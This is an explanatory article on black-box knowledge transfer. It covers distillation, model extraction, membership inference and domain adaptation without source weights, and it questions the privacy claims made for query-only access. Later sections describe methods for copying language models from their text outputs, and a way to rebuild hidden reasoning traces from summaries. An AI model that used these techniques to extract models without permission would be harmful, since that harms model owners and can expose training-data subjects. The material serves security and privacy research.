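# Black-box knowledge transfer: learning from a model through queries, and what its answers reveal

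## Query access, model release and the privacy argument

In black-box knowledge transfer, someone trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the answers of another, the source model, which they can query but cannot look inside. Researchers call this training distillation because the student learns to reproduce the source model's outputs. They call it model extraction when somebody copies a model through queries, usually without its owner's consent. Security researchers call the source model the "target" or "victim", while people who adapt a classifier to new data use "target model" for the student.

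The procedure is simple. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, break it into three steps: write prompts that probe the source model, send them and record the outputs, then train a student on the recorded pairs. This requires no access to the source model's internals or its training data. The main limit is the number of queries one can make.

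An owner who wants other people to benefit from a model can either release the model or keep it and answer queries. Researchers often recommend answering queries as the more private choice, especially when the training data consists of records about people. Evaluating that advice requires some background.

### From training records to answers

A neural network classifier that sorts photographs into dog, cat and fox is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, the developer trains the network on batches of labelled photographs. For each batch, the developer measures the network's error with a formula called the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

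For a new photograph, the network first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fox. Logits can be any number, so a step called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. For dog, this gives e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax.

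| | Dog | Cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities at temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probabilities at temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probabilities at temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities and lower ones sharpen them, but the ranking of the classes never changes.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common loss for a classifier, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. At temperature 1, the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a fox. Training lowers the loss on the training photographs, so a finished model tends to have a lower loss on them than on other photographs. Attacks on the privacy of training data commonly start from that gap.

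A language model does the same thing with many more classes, which are tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Temperature here controls how random the text is.

### What a query returns

The amount of this machinery that a caller gets to see varies a great deal. A deployed model may return any of the following:

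- A top label, such as "dog". This is a hard label.
- A label with a confidence value, such as "dog, 0.67". Liang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, take this as their standard case because commercial services often return no more.
- All the probabilities, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This is a soft label, and it shows how the classifier ranks the wrong answers as well as the right one.
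- Text, from a language model. Text alone also counts as a hard label, since the caller gets the chosen tokens without their probabilities.
- Token probabilities. The reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers the log probabilities of up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position, though support for such options differs between models.
- A reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards its final answer. Providers guard this closely. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, callers receive a summary written by a different model, or no readable reasoning at all, and no setting returns the raw trace.

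### Black-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and the activity inside the network, with the ability to continue training it. The paper calls partial access grey-box and includes sampling probabilities in that category, so a service that returns token probabilities gives more than black-box access.

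Other papers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *DINE*, call a classifier a black box even when it returns a probability for every class. *Make me an Expert* (2025), a paper on labelling image regions, reserves the term for models whose weights and logits are both hidden. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that holds the logs and prompts of a system it runs but not the weights of the underlying model.

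For privacy questions, the broad sense of "black-box" is the most useful: one can send inputs and read outputs, but sees nothing inside the model. This definition doesn't specify how much each output contains, so a claim that black-box access is safe means little until its author names the output type. White-box access means holding the weights, with the freedom to run, inspect and retrain the model. *AI Forensics* also counts access to the training records, but they are excluded here because an owner can release the weights and still keep every record.

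### Three things that can be private

The word "privacy" covers at least three different interests in this setting, and they belong to different people.

The people in the training records have an interest in what the model reveals about them, while the owner has an interest in keeping the source model secret, since its weights and design may have cost a great deal. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists model extraction among privacy attacks but notes that it exposes confidential information about a model, which may or may not harm individuals. Zhao and colleagues blur this distinction by treating the recovery of training data as one kind of model extraction.

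The people who send queries also have an interest in privacy, which conflicts with the other two. In the set-up of *DINE*, a user who wants to label a collection of records sends each one to the vendor's service. If those are medical images, the vendor receives the user's patients' data. A user who holds the weights can run the model on a private machine and send nothing to anyone, so withholding the weights protects the owner but can expose the user's data to the vendor.

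Papers often don't separate the privacy of the source's records and model from the privacy of new data sent to the model. *Black-Box Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Cross-Prompt Foundation Models* (2025) describes its setting as one that "fully preserves the client's privacy" because the source's records and parameters are unavailable. This reason covers the training records and the source model, but not the new data that passes through the vendor's interface.

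### Measuring what leaks

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Memorisation means that a model encodes specific training records, beyond what general patterns would let it predict. Training-data extraction means getting a model to output memorised records.

For some data sets, learning that a person's record was used in training reveals sensitive information, even if the record itself is never extracted. If a model's training data came only from patients with HIV, anyone confirmed to be in it has HIV. Extraction attacks also use membership inference to tell real training records from ones the model made up.

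Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. One player trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to choose either a record from that sample or a new one from the same source. The attacker gets the record, can query the model, and has to guess whether the record was in the sample. A simple attack guesses that it was whenever the model's loss on the record is below some threshold.

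Average accuracy, where 50% is chance, is the obvious score for such an attack but a misleading one, as Carlini and colleagues show with an invented example. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but B is useless, while A is a serious privacy breach for one user in a thousand. Average accuracy can also mislead for real attacks. Against a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where its membership guesses should have been most reliable.

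They therefore recommend the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of real members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging a fixed share of non-members, such as 0.1%. The loss attack scored zero on that measure. The measure has since become standard, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links it to the test in European data-protection law of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

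Even this measure averages over people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate the problem with a mock defence called "name and shame", which does nothing except reveal whether one particular record is in the training data. Over a data set of 50,000 records, no attack on it can have a true-positive rate more than 0.002 percentage points above its false-positive rate, so it passes the usual test while exposing one person completely. They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, where a strong attack had a true-positive rate of 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% across the whole set. They then retrained the classifier 20,000 times on random halves of the data to compute the same rate for each photograph separately, and for the most vulnerable one it was 99.9%. The exposed photographs were typically mislabelled or odd, such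 as a boat on land.

A low false-positive rate still leaves the question of how far to believe an accusation, which depends on how common members are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use this formula, where p is the share of members among the records the attacker tests, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

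precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

At the CIFAR-10 rates, where the attack finds 4% of members and wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members, about 98% of accusations are correct if half the tested records are members. That falls to 82% if one record in ten is a member, and to 29% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% of accusations to be correct when one record in ten is a member, which at a false-positive rate of 0.1% means finding about 17% of all members. They also require that the attack work with reasonable resources on a competitive model that has not overfitted (one that does nearly as well on new data as on its training data), and that membership reveal something sensitive. They conclude that the best-known attacks on classifiers are a weak threat by these criteria.

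This conclusion conflicts with the result of Aerni and colleagues less than it appears to. The arithmetic above applies to an attacker with a long list of strangers, but not to one who is interested in a single unusual person and has good reason to suspect that this person is in the data. The review also covers only classifiers, so it leaves open what a language model might reproduce from its training text.

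### The argument for sharing answers

Research on domain adaptation makes the fullest case for query access. Domain adaptation means making a classifier built on labelled records from one setting work on unlabelled records from another. Older methods need both sets of records in one place, but *DINE*, by Liang and colleagues, begins with the objection that privacy rules may forbid sharing medical records. It warns that sharing the trained model instead also carries a risk, because someone holding the weights might use generative techniques to recover the raw data. *RAIN*, by Peng, Ding and colleagues, gives the same reason for using only the model's outputs. The proposal is therefore that the owner answers queries and the user trains a student model on the answers. *DINE* lists "safe" first among the advantages of its method. In a 2024 paper, Liang and colleagues add that returning only hard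 labels would reduce the risk further. The setting is still in use, for instance in *3D-BBDA* (2026), which adapts classifiers of three-dimensional scans without the source data or the model's parameters.

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The training records stay with the owner.
2. Answers reveal less than weights.
3. A student trained without the records cannot reveal them.

Premise 3 mostly goes unstated in these papers, but their argument depends on it because the user gets full white-box access to the student. The same idea is explicit in a related technique, where the student trains only on artificial images and the source model's soft labels for them. Aerni and colleagues describe the intuition as the student never processing the private data. They warn that judging privacy by how little the artificial images resemble the originals can be highly misleading.

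The records stay with the owner in the sense that nobody sends the file. It would count against the premise if their content left anyway, for example if a query made the source model return a training record word for word or nearly so. A blurry composite of a typical class member would be much weaker evidence. NIST makes this distinction about model inversion, the attack that the 2024 paper gives as its reason for withholding weights. According to NIST, inverting a classifier produces images similar to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct them.

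The privacy argument for query access assumes that a model's answers reveal less than its weights. Anyone who holds the weights can compute every answer the model would give, so the weights contain at least as much information. But the answers could still reveal a lot. The argument would lose its force if attackers did about as well with answers alone as with weights, or if they could work out the weights from enough answers. The number of queries matters, because ten million answers can reveal far more than one. The rest of the service matters too, because a deployed system may also draw on private instructions and stored documents, which its answers can expose and a file of weights would not contain.

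The premise about the student can be tested directly. The training records shaped the source model's weights, which determined the answers used to train the student, so information about the records could reach the student. A researcher can run membership inference on the student, treating the source model's training records as the members, and check the most exposed records as well as the average. If the attack identifies those members at a rate clearly above its false-positive rate, the premise is false for those people. The premise would also be doubtful if students picked up characteristics of the source model from seemingly unrelated answers, because then nobody could make a set of answers safe by reading through it.

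A failed attack is harder to interpret because a stronger one might have succeeded. Aerni and colleagues found that evaluations of privacy defences often used weak attacks, or attacks not adapted to the defence, and so underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten. Ruling out untried attacks requires a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result.

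## Training a classifier on another classifier's answers

What a student can reveal about the source's training records depends on what it learns from the source's answers. The student trains to match those answers, so once the user has stored them, training doesn't require the correct label for any input.

### The distillation loss

Training requires a number for how far the student's answer is from the source's. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used in the 2015 paper that popularised distillation. For a single input,

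loss = sum over all classes of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the source's probability for a class and q is the student's. Suppose the source gives a photograph 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, while the student gives it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The loss is zero when the two answers are identical and positive otherwise. It falls fastest when each of the student's logits shifts in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which here means up by 0.2 for dog and down by 0.1 each for cat and fox. Shifts of exactly those amounts would change the student's probabilities to 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17 and lower the loss to 0.036. In practice, a training step changes the student's weights, which also affect its answers to every other input, so the student fits all the stored answers gradually and together.

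Hinton and colleagues also divided both sets of logits by a temperature before comparing them. At temperature 2, the source's probabilities in this example become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, the student's become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the loss is 0.025. The source's ranking of the unlikely classes now counts for more. A higher temperature also shrinks the training updates, so they multiplied the loss by the square of the temperature. A user who receives only probabilities can get the same result as dividing the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to sum to 1. Withholding the logits therefore doesn't hinder distillation if the owner returns all the probabilities.

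If the source returns only the label "dog", the student trains towards 1 for dog and 0 for cat and fox. It can no longer learn whether the source gave dog a probability of 70% or 99%, or that the source gave cat a higher probability than fox. With 65 classes, a hard label carries at most about six bits of information.

Yet the loss in accuracy can be slight. Ma, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Logits Generatively for Principled Black-Box Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on four image datasets, using 10,000 images each. Students that received hard labels scored within one percentage point of students that received soft ones. Their method does more than match answers, as explained below, and some other methods lose more accuracy with hard labels.

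### Choosing what to ask

The simplest queries are the user's own data, and the student's accuracy depends heavily on the number of images. Ma and colleagues tried to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was about 94% accurate. Their student reached 49% with 100 images, 70% with 1,000, 87% with 10,000 and 93% with 50,000. These conditions were favourable because the images came from the source model's own training set, while most users have data that differs from the source's.

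People who copy a model without permission often have no suitable data, and much of the research on queries comes from studying them. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models through the public prediction services of Amazon and BigML, and for the simplest types they could solve for the exact weights. In 2019 Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz showed with *Knockoff Nets* that photographs unrelated to the source's task can also serve as queries. A bird classifier has to give some answer to a photograph of a car, and from enough of these answers a student learns how the classifier divides up images in general. *Knockoff Nets* also used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to find the kinds of image that taught the student most per query.

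A user can also train a second network, called a generator, to make images instead of using real ones. Hanting Chen and colleagues did this in 2019, rewarding the generator for images that the source model classified confidently. When Ma and colleagues re-ran the method, its students scored 96% to 97% on handwritten digits but only 61% to 66% on CIFAR-10. The original version also needs more than black-box access, because it trains the generator by passing error signals back through the source model. Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues removed that requirement in 2021 by estimating the signals from extra queries. Their student reached 92% of the source's accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 20 million queries, 400 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

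The method of Ma and colleagues falls between these. The user trains a generator on private images and sends only the generated images to the source model. The generator takes one number per class and produces an image, so it works roughly as the source model in reverse. The source and the student both classify each generated image, and the user feeds both sets of scores back into the generator. The user then trains the student to reduce the difference between the two resulting images, as well as the ordinary distillation loss.

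One of their tests resembles the case of a user whose data differs from the source model's training data. The source model, trained on digits drawn by software, scored 74% on photographs of house numbers. A student trained on the source model's answers to images similar to the photographs scored 86%.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The house-number student was more accurate than the model it learned from, so it cannot have been an exact copy. Accuracy is the share of inputs a student labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the source, including inputs the source gets wrong. If a source is right on 90 images out of 100, an exact copy has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A student that is right on 95 of those images must disagree with the source on at least five.

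Matthew Jagielski and colleagues made this distinction central to the study of model extraction in 2020, because people copy models for different reasons. Someone who wants the service without paying for it needs accuracy, while someone who wants to use the copy to practice fooling the source model needs fidelity.

Fidelity probably matters more for the privacy of the training records too. Aerni and colleagues found that the photographs most exposed to membership inference were mislabelled or unusual. A model's answer on such a photograph depends most on whether the photograph was in its training data. A student that reproduces the source's peculiar answers therefore seems more likely to inherit traces of these records than one that corrects them. High average fidelity doesn't show that a student reproduces those answers, though, because the average barely reflects the few inputs where the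 source behaves strangely.

### Two hospitals

Suppose hospital A has trained a classifier on labelled scans of its own patients and lets others query it. Hospital B has thousands of scans but no labels, and its scanner produces images with different contrast and noise. B sends each scan to A's classifier once and stores the answers, a setup called black-box domain adaptation.

If B uses plain distillation, the student learns A's mistakes, and there will be many, because A's classifier was not trained on any images from B's scanner. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) includes a similar test on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar defects. The black-box source model was right on 55.5% of them, and a smaller student distilled from its answers was right on 50.3%. Using the small model to adjust each image before sending it to the source raised accuracy to 62.6%.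 B would get better answers this way, but would have to keep sending its scans to A for as long as it used the system.

To train a good model, B has to correct A's answers without any true labels. It can use the structure of its own data, since scans showing the same disease tend to resemble each other. The best-known methods do this in different ways.

#### IterLNL: treating the answers as noisy labels

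Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Black-Box Source Models*, treat A's top answers as labels, an unknown share of which are wrong. To estimate the share of wrong labels, their method, IterLNL, takes the share of scans on which A's classifier is more than 90% confident and moves it towards one half with a fixed curve, because confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. If 32% of scans pass the threshold, the curve raises the figure to 40%, and the method assumes that 60% of the labels are wrong.

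B then trains a student on all the scans and gradually drops those whose labels the student fits worst. Neural networks tend to learn simple, correct patterns before they learn errors, so a label the student still fits badly is probably wrong. By the midpoint of training, the student learns only from the best-fitting 40% of the scans. After training, the student relabels all the scans, and B repeats the procedure with the new labels.

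The selection has to happen separately within each class. In the VisDA benchmark, the source model trains on 152,000 computer-rendered images and then classifies 55,000 real photographs in 12 classes. The source was right on 2.3% of knives and 3.8% of trucks. When IterLNL chose the best-fitting images from all classes together, it discarded these two classes almost entirely, and the student ended with 0% on both. With separate selection, the student reached 74% on knives and 49% on trucks. Average accuracy over the 12 classes rose from the source's 49.6% to 67.0% after one round of relabelling and 80.1% after all rounds. Labelling 30 photographs per class by hand to measure the error rate directly added less than a percentage point.

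#### DINE: distilling, then fine-tuning

In *DINE*, Liang and colleagues keep the source model's confidence in its top class but drop its ranking of the other classes. An answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, because they consider the smaller values mostly noise when the data differs from the source's. The method therefore needs only a label and one number per query.

The student then trains with the distillation loss. After each pass through the data, B replaces every stored answer with a mixture of 60% of the old answer and 40% of the student's current one. If the student outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the example above, the new stored answer is 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. Two more loss terms use the structure of B's data. One blends pairs of images and trains the student to blend its answers in the same proportions. The other rewards confident answers on individual images and a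 wide spread of answers over the whole collection, which stops the student from assigning every image to the most common class.

In the second step, B discards the stored answers and fine-tunes the student on that last term alone. This raised average accuracy on three test transfers from 72.8% to 74.1%. Replacing the label and its confidence with hard labels alone lowered the final accuracy to 70.4%, while using the full set of probabilities raised it to 74.3%.

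#### ProDDing: prototypes and bias correction

ProDDing, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024 as a successor to DINE, combines each of A's answers with a second prediction based on B's own data. B passes its scans through a network that turns each one into a list of numbers describing its features. It then averages the lists for each class, using A's answers to decide which scans count towards which class. Each average is a prototype, which represents a typical example of the class in B's data. Each scan's distances to the prototypes give a second set of probabilities, and the student starts by imitating an equal mixture of that set and A's answer.

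The fine-tuning step is different too. When the student is at least 95% confident about a lightly altered copy of an image, its answer becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy. This tends to favour common classes, so during training B adds half the logarithm of each class's estimated share to that class's logit. The adjustment lowers the logit by 1.15 for a class that makes up 10% of the data and by 2.30 for one that makes up 1%, and the student has to learn higher scores for the rarer class to compensate.

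Over eight test transfers, the source model averaged 54.5% accuracy. Distillation without prototypes reached 60.2%, adding prototypes raised this to 62.6%, and the new fine-tuning step raised it to 65.0%. That step helped most on hard transfers. On one transfer from photographs to sketches, DINE's fine-tuning method lowered a distilled student's accuracy from 39.6% to 33.6%, while ProDDing's raised it to 42.6%.

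### How much the weights would add

If A handed over its classifier's weights, B could adapt the classifier directly. SHOT, a standard method for this, keeps the final layer fixed and retrains the rest on the unlabelled images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on VisDA and on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. A dash means the paper gives no main result on that benchmark.

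| Method | What B receives | Figures from | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | answers | Liang and colleagues, 2021 | 60.6 | 48.9 |
| IterLNL | answers | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | – | 80.1 |
| DINE | answers | Liang and colleagues, 2021 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| ProDDing | answers | Liang and colleagues, 2024 | 72.5 | – |
| SHOT | weights | Liang and colleagues, 2021 | 72.0 | 85.5 |
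| SHOT++ | weights | Liang and colleagues, 2021 | 73.0 | 87.5 |

Access to the model's weights helps little on Office-Home, but on VisDA it gave SHOT a lead of about ten points over DINE. Later black-box work closed that gap. In *A Separation and Alignment Framework for Black-Box Domain Adaptation*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues report 89.2% on VisDA and 74.5% on Office-Home with a method called SEAL. It separates the images the model handles well from those it handles poorly, then pulls the second group towards similar images in the first.

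Small differences between these figures mean little, because each team trained its own source models. For the ProDDing paper, Liang and colleagues re-ran the black-box methods starting from the same source models. SEAL scored 71.9% on Office-Home, 2.6 points below its published result. They also tried three other published black-box methods and could not match the reported results.

In one version of the re-runs, the source returns only hard labels, without confidence values. On Office-Home, ProDDing's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.6%, DINE's from 70.1% to 67.8% and SEAL's from 71.9% to 66.4%. An owner who withholds confidence values therefore lowers an honest user's accuracy by a few points and does little to stop a copier with a good method.

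Black-box adaptation also allows the student to be any type of model, whereas white-box methods usually assume that the user keeps the source's architecture. The table doesn't show this advantage. When Liang and colleagues used a stronger source model, DINE's student reached 80.5% on Office-Home with the same small architecture as in the table, and 85.1% on VisDA. Accepting answers instead of weights is often a good choice for hospital B, whatever the effect on A's patients.

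The highest recent scores come from adding a third model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 83.2% on Office-Home by combining the source's answers with those of a vision-language model, which has learned from captioned images and can label a picture given only the names of the classes. *Overcoming Learning Imbalance with Fusing Vision-Language Model Knowledge for Black-Box Domain Adaptation*, by Zeng and Zhang, takes the same approach. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because some of the knowledge comes from the vision-language model rather than the source. White-box methods can also use a vision-language model, as *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) does. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey of methods built on the vision-language model CLIP, finds that the gap between methods with and without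 the source's data is still narrowing.

The hospital may gain less from this than the benchmarks suggest. *Make me an Expert* warns that large general models may lose their advantage on data such as medical images, which differ greatly from their training data.

A user can also adapt to new data without training a student. In *3D-BBDA*, the user compares each three-dimensional scan with prototypes made from the user's own scans and combines the result with the source's answer. On scans with simulated defects, this cut the error rate from 35.9% to 32.1%, while a version of DINE adapted to the same scans raised it to 46.5%. The source's records can't leak into a student because none is trained, but the user needs the source for every new scan.

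### Whether anyone measured privacy

All of these black-box methods come with a claim about privacy, but the main experiments in *DINE*, the ProDDing paper and the papers by Zhang, Xia, Ma and their colleagues measure accuracy. None of the five papers runs membership inference on the student or tries to recover a training record from the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that offering only an interface avoids attacks that need the weights. Xia and colleagues write that detaching the user from the source's data and model "completely mitigates the issues of privacy", and Ma and colleagues write that their experiments show effective protection of both the user's data and the source model.

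Part of the claim must be true, because B never receives A's weights and so cannot use them to reconstruct A's training images. But B has the weights of a student whose training began with A's answers. Peng and colleagues argue that black-box students overfit to the source's data more than white-box students do, because a user who sees only outputs cannot separate the parts of the source's knowledge that transfer from the parts that do not. They treat this overfitting as an accuracy problem, but if they are right, it could also pass details specific to A's patients to B.

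There are reasons to think little information passes this way. B sees one answer per scan, IterLNL discards most of the labels it scores as least reliable, and DINE stops using the source's answers in its second step. The finished student also differs a lot from its source. DINE's accuracy on VisDA is 26.7 points above the source's, so the two must disagree on at least 26.7% of images, averaged over the classes. Still, low agreement on B's scans doesn't rule out that the student learned something about A's unusual patients.

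B's patients are exposed more directly. Zhang and colleagues say it is risky to reveal the source's data to the user "and vice versa", but their method sends all the user's images to the source. Ma and colleagues use a generator that is meant to prevent this, on the theory that generated images leave out the fine detail that identifies individuals. They did not test whether the generator does this, and a generator can memorise its training images too.

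Testing the student would take little work, because the benchmarks are public and the researchers trained the source models themselves, so they know exactly which images were members. The main obstacle is that researchers in the field tend to train the source model on every available image in the source's style, as Liang and colleagues did in *DINE*, which leaves no non-members in that style for comparison. Someone would have to train a source model on half of those images, distil a student from its answers to images in the other style (the equivalent of the other hospital's scans), and see whether an attacker holding the student could tell the two halves apart.

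## Training a language model on another model's text

Hospital B received one label for each scan it sent, but every token in a language model's reply is a hard label, so a 1,000-token reply gives the student 1,000 choices to imitate. The student also starts further along, because it is usually a trained language model and only has to learn how the source's replies differ from its own. The source and student have probably trained on many of the same web pages, which makes it harder to test what the student learned from the source.

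### Learning from stored replies

Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced sequence-level distillation in 2016 for machine translation. They had a large model translate its training sentences, then trained a small model on those translations instead of the human ones. Their best small model ran ten times faster than the large one and translated nearly as well. People now train chatbots the same way, by sending prompts to the source model, storing its replies and fine-tuning the student on the pairs.

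Fine-tuning compares the student with the stored reply one token at a time. Given the prompt and the reply so far, the student assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the stored reply. As with a classifier, the loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, and the loss for the reply is the sum over its tokens. If a reply has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. This is also the negative logarithm of 0.1, the probability that the student would write exactly this reply (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25). Training raises that probability without using the source's own probabilities.

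A large collection of replies shows how likely the source was to choose each token, which a single reply can't. Suppose, as in the dog, cat and fox example, that the source gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over many replies sampled at temperature 1, the student's average loss on this token is 0.887. A student that matched the source's probabilities exactly would still average 0.802, because the sampling is random. The difference of 0.085 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

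Training on sampled text therefore moves the student towards the same target as training on the full probabilities, but with more noise. An owner who withholds the probabilities mainly increases the number of queries a distiller needs. Text sampled at a low temperature reveals less about the source model, because unlikely tokens almost never appear.

Training on another model's plain text can work well. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model, R1, including the reasoning traces. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, compared with 79.8% for R1.

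### Correcting the student's own text

A student that learns only from the source's replies never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each step of writing something the source would not have written, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and the stored replies contain no examples of how to continue after such a mistake.

On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it writes itself. In the best-known versions, *MiniLLM* by Yuxian Gu and colleagues and generalised knowledge distillation by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, both from 2023, the student writes a reply and the source computes its own probabilities for the tokens at each position. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that a student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after learning from stored replies, and 74.4% after the team added on-policy distillation, which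 used about a tenth as much computing as reinforcement learning.

These methods need the source model's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so they are not black-box. A service that returns the 20 likeliest tokens alongside its own replies doesn't supply those probabilities. Nor does it supply the full token probabilities needed for ordinary distillation, the direct descendant of Hinton's method. In practice, people use these methods when they own the source model or can download its weights.

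Several newer methods need only the source's text. One is GAD, which Tianzhu Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2025 in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. It adds a third model, called a discriminator, which learns to tell the source's replies from the student's. The student gets a reward for replies that the discriminator mistakes for the source's. The student and discriminator train in alternation, so the discriminator keeps finding the differences that remain. A 14-billion-weight student trained this way became comparable to its source, GPT-5-Chat, on a test of chat replies graded by GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the student learned to write like the source, but much weaker evidence that it can solve the same hard problems.

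Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, describe a method called SODA that uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the source's reply as the winner and the student's as the loser. It trains on them with direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β(W − L)))

Here W is the logarithm of how many times more likely the student is to give the winning reply than it was before this training, L is the same quantity for the losing reply, and β is a constant the trainer chooses. W and L both start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the student moves towards the source's reply and away from its own. The formula uses only the student's probabilities, so the source needs to supply only text. A similar method, LoRD, repeats the comparison with fresh replies from the student as it improves.

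A caller can also ask the source to grade the student's replies, then use the grades as a reward. The grades are text like any other answer, and training on them corrects the mistakes the student itself makes.

### The value of a reasoning trace

A model's answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while its reasoning trace contains the steps that led to it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for people who distil models without permission.

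According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October announcement, a student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. A student trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer repairs. The article doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it is unclear whether the summaries provided most of the available gain or very little of it.

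OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, makes a similar comparison. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), students given exact traces did better than students given summaries after fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning on coding and defensive security tasks. All the students started from the same base model, and those without exact traces got the final answers along with the summaries, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet. Both companies hide their traces and benefit from evidence that hiding them matters, but their results agree, and a longer, more detailed text should teach more.

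Summaries may protect less than these comparisons suggest, because a distiller can fill in the missing steps. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, researchers trained a separate model to write a plausible full trace from the material the service returns. An 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on these reconstructions solved 52.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 16.4% when it learned from the summaries and answers. Students sometimes learned more from reconstructed traces than from real ones, which contain backtracking and dead ends. Part of the student's new ability must have come from the model that wrote the reconstructions, so the result doesn't show that the source's actual reasoning leaked.

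### Six extraction attacks and ten defences

Researchers who propose a method of copying language models usually test it on their own choice of models, prompts and query budget, so their results are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 that holds those conditions constant. It compares six copying methods using the same source model, starting student and number of queries. The attacker sees only text, not token probabilities.

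| Method | Where the queries come from | How the student trains |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | A shared pool | Fine-tuning on the source's replies |
| Model Leeching | Pool questions inserted into prompt templates | Fine-tuning on cleaned-up replies |
| QEDKS | Starting questions expanded with templates and follow-ups | Fine-tuning on the source's replies |
| LoRD | A shared pool | Repeated comparison of the source's and student's replies |
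| SODA | A shared pool | Preference training on pairs of replies |
| GAD | A shared pool | Rewards from a discriminator |

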